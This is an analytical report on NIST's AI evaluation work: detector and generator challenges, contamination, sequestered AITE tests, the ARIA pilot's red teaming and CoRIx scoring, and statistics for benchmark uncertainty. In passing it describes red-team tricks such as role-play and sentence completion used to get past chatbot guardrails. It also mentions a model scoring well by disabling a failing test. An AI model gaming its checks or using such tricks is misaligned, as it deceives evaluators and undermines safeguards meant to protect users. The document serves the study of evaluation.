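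The pilot also counted some strange results as successes for generators. One detector had an AUC of 0.008 against a university team's generator because it scored nearly all the machine summaries below the human ones. The generator had fooled the detector, but its summaries could still be distinguished from human writing, since reversing the detector's scores would have given an AUC of 0.992.

A generator could also have done well by copying sentences from the source articles. The detectors didn't have those articles, so they couldn't have traced the copied text, which was written by humans. Such summaries might have been poor, but the published analysis used only the AUC and Brier scores, and the pilot did not assess whether summaries were factually correct.

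Iyer and colleagues list several limitations. The pilot covered only summaries, which may not represent conversation, fiction or technical writing. It assumed that each text was wholly human or wholly machine-made, although many people now write with AI help. Some detectors may have relied on habits of the particular people who wrote the human summaries. The findings also may not hold for other data. Lee and Iyer presented their figures as descriptive statistics, without estimates of uncertainty, and warned that the results would apply to actual uses only to the extent that the test sets resembled them.

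### Measuring what people believe

The pilot measured whether software could tell machine text from human text. NIST left measuring whether people would believe the text to the next stage. Its plan for the 2026 text round defines a believability score as the share of the general public that would believe a text's main message (NIST, 2026). Detectors have to predict this share and also judge whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

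The plan adds a third kind of team, the prompters, who write instructions for the generators. For each topic, they write one set of prompts for accurate text and another for misleading text that people will find convincing. NIST's *GenAI* page for the text round says the misleading texts can be used to train detectors to recognise such material.

The competition gains its first reference point outside the competing systems by asking how many people believe a text. NIST plans to check the predictions against human judgements. The result will still depend on which people it asks and when, because a false story that convinces most readers one month may convince fewer after newspapers debunk it.

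NIST has had some trouble deciding what should count as success. Under the February plan, a detector does well if it gives misleading texts low believability scores. But if 80% of readers would believe a lie, the correct prediction is 0.8, so the plan would penalise an accurate detector. On its later web page, NIST instead asks for predictions that correlate with what people believe. The plan also corrected the pilot's odd treatment of very low AUCs, which NIST now called "an artifact of over-deception", by making 0.5 the target for generators. On the web page, NIST again accepts any AUC at or below 0.5.

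The plan scheduled the main phases for July to October 2026, but NIST postponed them without setting new dates. In late October, NIST was still preparing to accept trial submissions. It had also announced a competition on image watermarks, hidden signals that a developer embeds in a generated picture so that software can identify it. Teams would compete at embedding and detecting the marks, but NIST had not yet published the evaluation plan.

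### How test answers get into training data

In the pilot, teams downloaded the test texts and ran their own systems on them. For the 2026 text round, teams must submit their detectors and generators, which NIST will run on its own servers with data the teams never see. This protects against contamination, where a model's training data include material from the test.

Contamination often happens by accident. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. A published benchmark's questions and answers can end up in that text, perhaps because a paper or forum post quotes them. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can search their training data for exact copies, but they may miss a paraphrase or a translation, and outsiders usually can't search the data.

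Suppose a model can work out 60% of the questions on a 1,000-question benchmark. If it has memorised the answers to 200 and works out 60% of the remaining 800, it scores 68%. A better model that works out 65% and has memorised none will rank below it. Adding more questions of the same kind would not remove this error, because the error consistently favours the first model.

### AITE and its secret data

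NIST built its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) around this problem. Kelley (2026) reported the programme's launch on 27 July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. AITE tests models on sequestered data, which NIST keeps private. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else has access to, and learns how well top models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. A hospital could thus find out which model reads its scans best without publishing the scans.

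NIST plans four phases. It will begin with a very limited number of new tests and models while it works out its procedures, then add a small number with more varied tasks, then a large number, and then keep expanding as needs change. It hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests. The phases have no dates because they depend on NIST's capacity and on how many people take part.

AITE opened with three tests that require a model to interpret images, and with results from one model. NIST's *AITE Overview* identifies the model only as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. The table gives its scores from NIST's *AITE Test Results*, with 95% confidence intervals. Lower scores are better on every test. The last column shows what a system could score without looking at the images.

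| Test | What the model must decide | Trials | Example model's score | Score without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Whether part of a measurement diagram shows no dot, one dot or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | 0.22 or lower |
| Genomics | Whether all the listed genetic variants are correct | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.50 |
| Video events | Whether three frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1.00 |

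In mid-August 2026 this was still the only model on the results page, and there was no news of others by early December.

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons, and physicists have to tune them by hand. The model gives a probability for each of the three states, and NIST (2026) scores it by the mean squared error, which works like a Brier score with three outcomes. If the right answer is one dot, a system that always gives each state a probability of one third has an error of

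$$\frac{(1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2}{3} \approx 0.22$$

The example model did worse than the uninformative answer, but it may still have recognised some states. If it always gave a single state a probability of 100%, and the labels were equally definite, an error of 0.27 would mean it was right about 60% of the time. In that case, it would have done worse only because it was overconfident.

That explanation does not apply to the genomics result. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome, and the test uses regions where variants are hard to identify. NIST (2026) averages two error rates, the share of faulty variant lists that the model accepts and the share of correct lists that it rejects. Tossing a coin would score 0.5 on average, and the model did slightly but clearly worse.

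The video result looks excellent by comparison, but it depends on an unusual formula. NIST (2026) assumes that events occur in 1% of cases and that a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a missed event. After rescaling, so that a system that never raises the alarm scores 1, the cost is

$$C = P_{\text{miss}} + 1980\, P_{\text{false alarm}}$$

The test has only 3,000 trials, so a single false alarm would add at least 1980/3000, or 0.66, to a model's score. If NIST applied the formula as published, the example model's score of 0.069 means it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events.

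This also makes the confidence interval too narrow. NIST calculates it by bootstrapping, which rescores many random samples drawn from the test's own trials, so when the trials contain no false alarms, the samples contain none either. But a model with a true false alarm rate of 0.1% could easily produce no false alarms in 3,000 trials or fewer, and its long-run cost would be about 2, twice the cost of never raising the alarm.

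The weights are debatable too. NIST treats the harm of a false alarm as the time a dispatcher spends checking the images. A fire service might well consider a missed fire worse than that, and different weights could change how the models rank on the same answers.

### What secrecy leaves open

Testing a model on secret data can show that it did not memorise the answers, but developers can still prepare for the test because NIST publishes the task and the scoring rule. A company could collect thousands of other quantum dot diagrams and train a model on them. This would be legitimate and would make the model better at classifying such diagrams, but a higher score would not mean that it had become better at science in general. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the labels for mistakes, which they can do with a public benchmark.

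The video test shows that even secret data can differ from the situation a test is meant to represent. Its events are scripted and mostly filmed from a distance. NIST picked three frames for each possible event, and when an event did occur, the frames show its beginning, middle and end. A model monitoring a city's cameras would have to find the right moments itself, in footage of people who are not acting.

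NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks. NIST thinks some generalisation might become possible with many tests. More tests would help only if they resembled the uses people care about. Checking this would require comparing models' scores with how well they perform in those uses. For the video test, that could mean running the same models on a month of real footage and counting the emergencies they missed. NIST's specifications for the three tests include no such comparison.

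## What did NIST's ARIA pilot measure?

AITE scores a model's answers, but not what people do with them. NIST had already begun another programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), that includes users in the test. In the June 2024 draft of its pilot plan, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) argued that language models have too many uses for tests based on ground truth, which they called "irrelevant for measuring accuracy" and unable to assess harm. This broke sharply with the approach NIST had taken since its first speech tests. In the August revision, *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) removed the sentence dismissing ground-truth tests and wrote only that the many uses of language models require new tools and methods.

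The milder wording fits what ARIA does. Someone judging whether a chatbot has given away the ending of a television series has to know the ending. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that the people who judge the conversations receive reference material for this purpose. ARIA doesn't assume that each prompt has one correct answer, since any number of holiday plans could be good, but it still supplies the facts needed to decide whether an answer breaks a rule.

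### Scripts, attackers and ordinary users

ARIA tests applications at three levels. In the pilot, the applications were chatbots built on language models. In model testing, a script sends each application the same prompts to confirm that it works as its developer claims. In red teaming, people attack the application and try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary task. The testers don't know which application they are using.

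NIST did not want to run these tests with real private data or real weapons information, so it designed three harmless scenarios to stand for more serious risks:

| Scenario | What the application must do | Risk that the scenario stands for | Scripted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing the plot | Easier access to restricted information | 3 |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences | Worse performance for some groups of users | 8 |
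| Pathfinder | Give factual travel advice | Confidently stated falsehoods | 5 |

Each scenario has a guardrail, a rule about what the application may and may not tell the user. An application violates it by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. A TV chatbot that refused to discuss any series would therefore violate its guardrail. A red teamer could break the Pathfinder guardrail by getting the application to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

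NIST collects two kinds of evidence about each conversation. Trained annotators read it and answer set questions, such as whether the application violated its guardrail, gave relevant and up-to-date answers, or came across as persuasive. The human testers also fill in a questionnaire. Field testers rate how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and say whether they trust the application. Red teamers report how many attacks they tried and how many worked.

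Comparing the two can reveal problems that either alone would miss. If Pathfinder invents a train and the user happily plans a trip around it, a satisfaction survey would record a success, and an accuracy test would record the error but not that the user believed it. Schwartz and colleagues use the term "exposure-perception gap" for the difference between what users saw and what they thought they saw. But they tell annotators not to attribute intent to an application, so ARIA can record that a chatbot made a false statement but not whether it was trying to deceive.

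### Seven annotators and 508 conversations

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the report that NIST published in November 2025 as NIST AI 700-2. The testing window ran from September to October 2024. Seven annotators judged 508 conversations and produced 1,582 annotations, of which 964 belonged to the category that covers guardrail violations (NIST (2025) gives the counts in the report's appendices). The answers to the guardrail question were:

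| Did the application violate its guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| Not reached, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |

Calibration in ARIA means bringing the annotators into line with one another. It has no equivalent of the reference weight used to calibrate a scale. Under the design document, annotators meet regularly to discuss ambiguous cases, and a formal review settles disagreements by consensus. If they can't agree, NIST keeps the different answers rather than taking a majority vote. This process should make the annotations more reliable, but the annotators can still agree on a poor reading of the rule.

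Violations made up 29% of the yes and no answers before calibration and 18% after it. The 11-percentage-point drop can't be attributed to calibration alone, because the two figures come from different sets of conversations. The 267 calibrated answers can't cover all 508 conversations, and the 964 earlier annotations count many conversations twice. Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use, since some of the conversations were deliberate attacks.

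The share before calibration would be 40% if all 111 undecided answers were violations, and 25% if none were. If the answers were independent, the sampling error on either figure would be only about 3 percentage points each way. Deciding what counts as a violation thus added more uncertainty than the limited number of conversations did, even for rules as simple as these. This is definitional uncertainty, and annotating more conversations would not reduce it.

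### How a meal planner came to score 6.30

NIST's Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) combines the annotations and questionnaires. It converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk, and then summarises the answers step by step. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting structure a measurement tree. Its leaves are individual answers, and each branching point summarises what lies below it. NIST published the trees for three of the applications as examples.

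For the meal planner, the scripted conversations produced five scores, all from annotators. They were 9.00 for not operating as claimed, 7.00 for ignoring the request, 5.33 for guardrail violations, 4.24 for out-of-date information and 5.95 for user dissatisfaction. The model testing score is their average:

$$\frac{9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95}{5} = 6.30$$

The other two levels also use what the testers reported:

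| Level | Annotators' score | Testers' own score | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | – | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |

Each level's score is the average of the two scores before it, where both exist. Those two are averages over several questions, except for the field testers' score, which is a median. The overall score is the highest of the three level scores, 6.30. Their average would have been 4.16. Greenberg and colleagues state these rules, and applying them to the other two applications gives the published totals of 2.88 for a travel planner and 4.29 for a TV chatbot.

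Schwartz and colleagues chose a structure that would prevent a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another, as it could in Stanton and Jensen's equation for trust. Taking the maximum at the top of the tree does this, so an application that fails under attack doesn't get a better score just because ordinary users like it.

Below the top level of the index, averaging lets strengths and weaknesses cancel out again. Guardrail violations are one of eight scores that make up the annotators' half of the meal planner's red teaming result. If that score had been 10, the worst possible, instead of 4.24, the red teaming score would have risen only from 3.39 to 3.75, and the overall score would still have been 6.30. The guardrail score matters most for a chatbot that guards dangerous information, but the index gives it the same weight as whether the answers contained padding.

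Measurement error also tends to push a maximum upward. If an application's true score is 4 at all three levels, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest measured score will average about 4.85. The excess grows with the errors, so small samples tend to overstate the risk. A developer could therefore lower an application's expected score just by paying for more test sessions.

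The meal planner may be an example. Its total comes entirely from the level with the least varied data, a script of eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The script asks for versions for a vegetarian, someone with nut allergies and a patient with coeliac disease, and one prompt requests them "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores came from small samples. They suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators noticed, that the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real use.

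The annotators' scores are evidence against the idea that users simply missed the problems. On whether the application operated as claimed, annotators gave the script 9.00 and the field testers' conversations 1.88. Because the same kind of judge scored both, the conversations themselves must have differed. Whether 6.30 or 2.80 better describes the meal planner depends on whether its future users will behave more like the script or more like the field testers.

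The TV chatbot's total of 4.29 has a different problem, which is that it reflects dissatisfaction more than leaked spoilers. It comes from field testing, where the typical tester gave the application middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers. The total also depends on using the median of the field testers' answers. With the mean, field testing would have scored 3.46, and red teaming, at 3.55, would have been the worst level.

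### What the index leaves uncertain

The scores are hard to interpret, partly because the pilot was small. Greenberg and colleagues report analyzing 196 annotated sessions, with 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, while the plan for a fully operational ARIA was to use hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. The plan also called for the pilot's field testers to be federal employee volunteers, who might use chatbots differently from the general public.

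On low-value information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming, and in field testing they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42. Three chatbots with different tasks are unlikely to match so closely by chance. The question about low-value information belongs to a category that had only 65 annotations in the whole pilot, so the scores may come from pooled data or very little data. According to the design document, that category also covers only conversations with a guardrail violation. If the pilot followed this rule, the index averages some scores from all conversations with others from only those with a violation.

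The index is named for contextual robustness, which Schwartz and colleagues define as an application's ability to maintain its functionality across real-world contexts. It measures how bad the worst level is, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how much performance changes between contexts. For example, an application that scores 4 at every level has the same total, 4, as one that scores 0, 0 and 4. Only the first maintains its functionality, though at a mediocre standard.

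It also covers only one of the AI RMF's seven characteristics, "valid and reliable". Schwartz and colleagues had planned to start with four dimensions and expand to ten. After testing, NIST decided which questions counted towards this characteristic, and it says it could build that step into the design of future evaluations. Choosing beforehand would be better, because anyone who picks the questions after seeing the answers can influence the result, even unintentionally.

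NIST warns that comparing the three example applications is not meaningful, because each did a different task. The travel planner's score of 2.88 therefore does not show that it is less than half as risky as the meal planner. TREC's scores had no absolute meaning either, but its users could compare search engines that had worked on the same topics. ARIA's pilot had seven applications and only three scenarios, so some applications must have shared a task, and NIST could have compared those. Greenberg and colleagues explain that they avoided rankings because the index did not yet account for measurement uncertainty. They are considering bootstrapping and Bayesian methods to include it.

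### From spoilers to dangerous knowledge

The most ambitious claim behind the pilot is that a harmless task can show how an application would handle a harmful one. In the June draft, the TV scenario was a proxy for access to information about things like "dangerous biological materials". The August plan broadened this to include private data and intellectual property. Schwartz and colleagues argue that a proxy removes the sensitive content (the "what") but keeps the pattern of behaviour (the "how"). A red teamer trying to get a chatbot to reveal how a TV series ends can use the same tricks as someone who wants a recipe for a weapon, such as role-playing or asking the chatbot to complete a sentence.

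Proxies let NIST publish the task, recruit testers who lack security clearances and give annotators an episode guide instead of hiring biologists. NIST has used proxies before. Its speaker recognition tests, which began in 1996, used recorded telephone conversations to study a problem that banks and call centres face.

That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the speaker recognition test uses recorded voices, which changes the setting but not the property being tested. In the TV scenario, the restricted content changes, and the mechanism that protects it may change too. A team that builds a TV chatbot has to add its own rule against spoilers, perhaps as an instruction or a filter. Protection against requests for weapons comes largely from the company that trained the underlying model and from filters designed for that subject. A chatbot could therefore reveal spoilers but reliably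 block requests for weapons, or the reverse.

The proxy is more convincing for private data, because a company that builds a customer service chatbot also has to add its own rule about who may see which records, much as the TV team does.

A more capable model probably follows an instruction about spoilers more reliably, and it probably also contains more information about dangerous chemistry. If so, the applications that do best on the spoiler test could be the ones whose failures would be most serious. A developer can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data, which would lower the real risk without affecting the spoiler test.

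A combined count of violations also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, which can differ in how much harm they do. Suppose chatbot A releases prohibited content in 1 of 100 conversations and withholds permitted content in 9, while chatbot B does each in 5. Both violate their guardrails in 10% of conversations. A television fan might well prefer B because it withholds permitted content less often. If the prohibited content could help someone make a weapon, A is clearly the better choice because it releases that content less often.

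Evaluators could test the proxy's predictive validity by running the same applications on spoilers and, in a secure setting, on restricted material, then checking whether the two rankings agree. Even if all seven applications took both tests, that would be too few to learn much, because the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Evaluators could also check whether the particular tricks that extract spoilers extract restricted material, which would need fewer applications. Schwartz and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that each round of ARIA would establish how well its scenarios approximate the underlying risks. The pilot's index scores cover only the proxy tasks, so they can't establish this. For now, a good result on TV Spoilers is evidence that an application follows a disclosure rule its developers gave it.

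The other two scenarios are closer to the risks they represent. Pathfinder samples the risk of confident falsehoods directly, because an invented train is one, though it covers only travel. Meal Planner represents unequal performance between groups. To measure that, NIST would have to compare how well the application serves different groups, and nineteen field testers are too few for that comparison.

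### An exercise that NIST did not publish

In another ARIA exercise, in October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST organised it with Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI. The researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

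Wired reported in August 2025 that the results had never been published. A participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and wrote that the unpublished report documented the group's attacks. The Decoder attributes the decision not to publish to political pressure. The participant mentions that it was January 2025, the month the administration changed, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. The timing makes a political motive plausible, but it doesn't show who made the decision or why.

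The figure of 139 depends on how long the researchers tried and what they counted as new, so it does not measure how vulnerable the systems were. Descriptions of the attacks would have been more useful than the count, because developers could have used them to fix the flaws and other testers could have tried them on new models. Withholding the report also distorts the public record, because NIST's publications describe chatbots that plan meals but not the attacks that worked. Common-task evaluation depended on a scorer with no stake in the result, and such a scorer also has to publish results that someone in government may find inconvenient.

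### Tests that each organisation designs for itself

Since the pilot, NIST has put much of its effort into helping organisations run their own tests. On 18 September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for anyone who wants to run one. Mark Przybocki, who co-wrote the manual and heads the NIST division that runs such evaluations, had said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe a complex AI system. According to the same article, agencies and industries will be able to adjust future ARIA scores to their own tolerance for risk.

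NIST had released a more general method for comment on 7 August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts with its own objectives and develops a customised assessment in four stages, so assessments can differ between organisations, unlike the standard events and scoring of a decathlon. Each assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The method is meant to work for anything from a simple statistical model to an AI agent. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

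NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a planned international standard, takes a similar approach. It concentrates on definitions and does not prescribe particular methods, because NIST judged that the field was changing too fast. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets the needs of a particular use. A meal planner that never suggests nuts to people with nut allergies might pass verification but fail validation in a hospital kitchen, because some patients can't chew the meals it suggests. The outline defines testing more narrowly, as determining a measurable characteristic by a repeatable procedure.

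NIST also concedes in the outline that evaluators can't turn some requirements into testable criteria, and that heavily debated objectives, including some about ethical behaviour, "may never be fully addressable" by these methods. It adds that evaluators who narrow a rich concept such as user satisfaction to a few countable metrics may get more repeatable results but lose part of what they wanted to know. In August 2026 NIST still listed this standard as an outline. Once NIST has a full draft, it will pass the text to the US committee that contributes to international AI standards, and will have no special control over the result.

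There are good reasons to let organisations design their own tests. Validation requires knowing the intended use, and a hospital knows its patients better than NIST does. A general test of meal planning would probably omit most of what matters in a hospital's kitchen.

The drawback is that results become harder to compare. Three organisations could apply three defensible rules to the pilot's published scores for the meal planner. One interested only in ordinary use would report the field testing score of 2.80, one that averaged the levels would report 4.16, and one that followed NIST's rule would report 6.30. The highest score is more than twice the lowest, even though all three describe the same application and are based on the same conversations. If the organisations also wrote their own prompts and recruited their own testers, nobody could tell how much of a difference between two reports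 came from the applications and how much from the tests. A vendor could also choose whichever design made its product look best, as with the fairness metrics in NIST's catalogue.

Greenberg and colleagues' mathematics makes the same point more formally. They define when one measurement tree counts as no worse than another. With higher scores meaning more risk, and $s_k$ for the score at branching point $k$,

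$$T_1 \preceq T_2 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad s_k(T_1) \le s_k(T_2) \ \text{ for every } k$$

The definition applies only if both trees have the same structure and summarise their data in the same way. Even then, many pairs of trees can't be ranked. If one travel planner scores 2 in model testing and 4 in red teaming, and another scores 3 in both, neither tree ranks above the other because each planner is better on one of the two. Two organisations with differently shaped trees could compare at most the parts their trees have in common.

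Results from different organisations are easier to make comparable when they are published as trees rather than single scores. If organisations asked some of the same questions and released the answers, a reader could recalculate everyone's results under one rule. In its outline, NIST wants evaluators to report what they could and couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are and why they made their choices. A buyer could learn from such a report that two scores are not comparable. To make them comparable, the organisations would have to agree on a common set of tasks and questions alongside their own, and somebody neutral would have to maintain it.

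## What does a benchmark score measure, and how uncertain is it?

Benchmarks give evaluators a common set of tasks, but it is often unclear what a model's percentage of right answers means. In their post on open problems in measurement, Keller and colleagues at CAISI criticize some published results for omitting error bars and many comparisons between models for ignoring uncertainty. CAISI addressed this in two publications. NIST AI 800-2, a draft from 30 January 2026, covers how to run a benchmark and report the result, and NIST AI 800-3, from February 2026, covers the statistics.

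NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* reports that CAISI wrote the draft mainly for technical staff who evaluate models, and based it partly on its own tests of frontier models. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, in which software scores the answers. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that CAISI thinks these benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They are less suited to subjective tasks and to tasks that involve people, such as ARIA's conversations.

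There was no news of a final version by early December 2026. CAISI had meanwhile released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers another kind of test, studies of how much a model helps people do a task. Comments on it are due by 22 February 2027.

### Nine practices

NIST AI 800-2 contains nine practices in three groups, going by the numbering in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide that builds on the draft, covers most of them in more detail. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States.

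Suppose a chemical company wants a model to answer questions from its laboratory staff. Under the first practice, the company states its objective, including how it will use the results (such as to choose between two models) and the construct it wants to measure (such as the ability to answer working chemists' questions correctly).

The company then chooses a benchmark, recording whether each candidate measures the construct itself or only a proxy. A multiple-choice chemistry exam is a proxy, because staff won't supply four possible answers with their questions. The Network also advises checking how difficult the benchmark is and whether models may have seen the answers in training. If two models score 98% and 99%, the benchmark is too easy to show which is better.

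The Network warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards constructs that a machine can easily score. Software can mark a multiple-choice answer, but an explanation of why a reaction failed needs a chemist or another language model to judge it. The Network wants evaluators to validate language-model judges against human judgements on a representative sample. The TREC disputes suggest that evaluators should also check judgements of the best systems separately, since LLM and human judges disagreed most about those.

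The third practice is to fix the protocol, which includes the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring. NIST proposes four principles for this: comparability between models, external validity (test conditions that resemble actual use), cost control and performance optimisation, which means adjusting the set-up so that a model performs as well as it can. Comparability and optimisation can conflict, because a prompt that suits one model may lead another to underperform. The Network resolves this by scoring all answers in the same way but letting the prompts differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

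Evaluators who keep rewriting a prompt until the score goes up will overstate the model's performance if they then report the score on the same items. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. On a small benchmark, this makes the final score imprecise. With 200 items, only 40 to 60 are left for the final score, and a result of 75% on 50 items has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. The Network adds that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

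The protocol also specifies how long the model may reason, whether its safeguards are on, and which provider runs it, since providers may serve the same model with different capabilities. Smith reports that CAISI considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially important, because a model with access can look up the answers.

The next three practices concern writing the code, running the evaluation and debugging it. The Network recommends running small trials first, keeping full logs, and reading the transcripts of failures. The average score doesn't show whether a model scored badly because the company's software accepts only "B" and marks "The answer is B" wrong, or scored well by cheating, for example by disabling a test that its program fails.

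The last three practices are to analyse the results statistically, share the details and make qualified claims. The company could reasonably claim that a model answered 75% of the questions in this exam correctly, but that result would not justify claiming that the model is as good as a chemist. If the company adds a margin of error, it has to decide which quantity the margin applies to.

### The same questions or similar ones

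Suppose the model gets 150 of the 200 questions right, or 75%. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger population, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy across that population is

$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.75 \pm 0.06$$

or 69% to 81%. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the report that NIST numbers AI 800-3, call this quantity generalised accuracy. They distinguish it from benchmark accuracy, which is the model's performance on these exact 200 questions. A metrologist would call them two measurands, and their uncertainties differ even when the evaluator estimates both from the same 150 right answers.

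If the model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75%, with no uncertainty. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so another run might produce 146 or 153 right answers. Benchmark accuracy is then the model's average over very many runs. A developer who wants to know whether an update has made a model worse on a fixed set of questions needs only benchmark accuracy. The chemical company needs generalised accuracy, because its staff will ask questions that are not in the exam.

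The choice of measure can affect which model is judged better. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Suppose a second model gets 160 of the 200 questions right, including 30 that the first got wrong, but misses 20 that the first got right. If both models always give the same answer to the same question, the second is certainly better on these 200 questions. But its estimated lead across similar questions is 5 points, give or take about 7, so the first model might still be the better choice for the company.

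### What repeated runs can add

An evaluator can reduce the effect of a model's randomness by asking each question several times. Let $n$ be the number of questions and $K$ the number of runs. The variance of the average score, as an estimate of generalised accuracy, is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the model's chance of a right answer varies between questions, and $\sigma_w^2$ measures how much its results vary between runs on the same question. Extra runs reduce only the second term. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the variance includes only the second term.

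The table gives 95% margins, in percentage points, for three imaginary models that each average 75% on the 200 questions. The steady model always gets the same 150 right. The mixed model always gets the same 100 right and has a 50% chance of getting each of the others right. The erratic model has a 75% chance of getting each question right.

| Model | Benchmark accuracy, 1 run | Generalised accuracy, 1 run | Benchmark accuracy, 10 runs | Generalised accuracy, 10 runs |
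|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | ±6.0 | 0 | ±6.0 |
| Mixed | ±4.9 | ±6.0 | ±1.5 | ±3.8 |
| Erratic | ±6.0 | ±6.0 | ±1.9 | ±1.9 |

For the steady model, ten runs are no better than one. An evaluator who treated them as 2,000 independent answers would report a margin of 1.9 points for generalised accuracy when the correct margin is 6.0. Halving the correct margin would take about 800 questions. For the mixed model, repetition reduces the margin for generalised accuracy, but not below about 3.5 points without more questions.

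Repeated runs also help the evaluator tell the three kinds of model apart, because each would get about 150 answers right in a single run.

NIST's own comparison agrees with the middle row. Evaluators often calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by $\sqrt{n}$. NIST found that this method gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy, though more runs per question can narrow them. It also found that the method gives wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

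### A model of ability and difficulty

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also tried a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical technique that is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, the chance $p_{ij}$ that language model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on the language model's ability $a_j$ and the question's difficulty $d_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i, \qquad d_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

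The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which is 0 when right and wrong answers are equally likely and rises as a right answer becomes more likely. The second part treats difficulties as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$.

A language model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, a 50% chance if the difficulty is 1.5 and an 18% chance if it is 3. Its generalised accuracy is the average of this chance over all difficulties, which is about 75% if $\tau$ is also 1.5. This is lower than 82% because hard questions reduce the chance of a right answer by more than easy ones raise it.

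Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues applied the technique to 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (which includes logic and word problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The estimates of generalised accuracy were close to those from ordinary averaging but had narrower intervals.

The analysis also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly difficult for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different things may be difficult for people and for models, or that the ratings may be wrong even for people. Selecting the questions rated hardest may therefore not make a test harder for models.

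A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. But compared with the argument task, models on the table task were more consistent when they answered the same question again, and their performance varied more from one question to another. A developer who wants to improve the table result could look for the questions that models usually fail. For the argument result, it might help more to find out why answers to the same question change.

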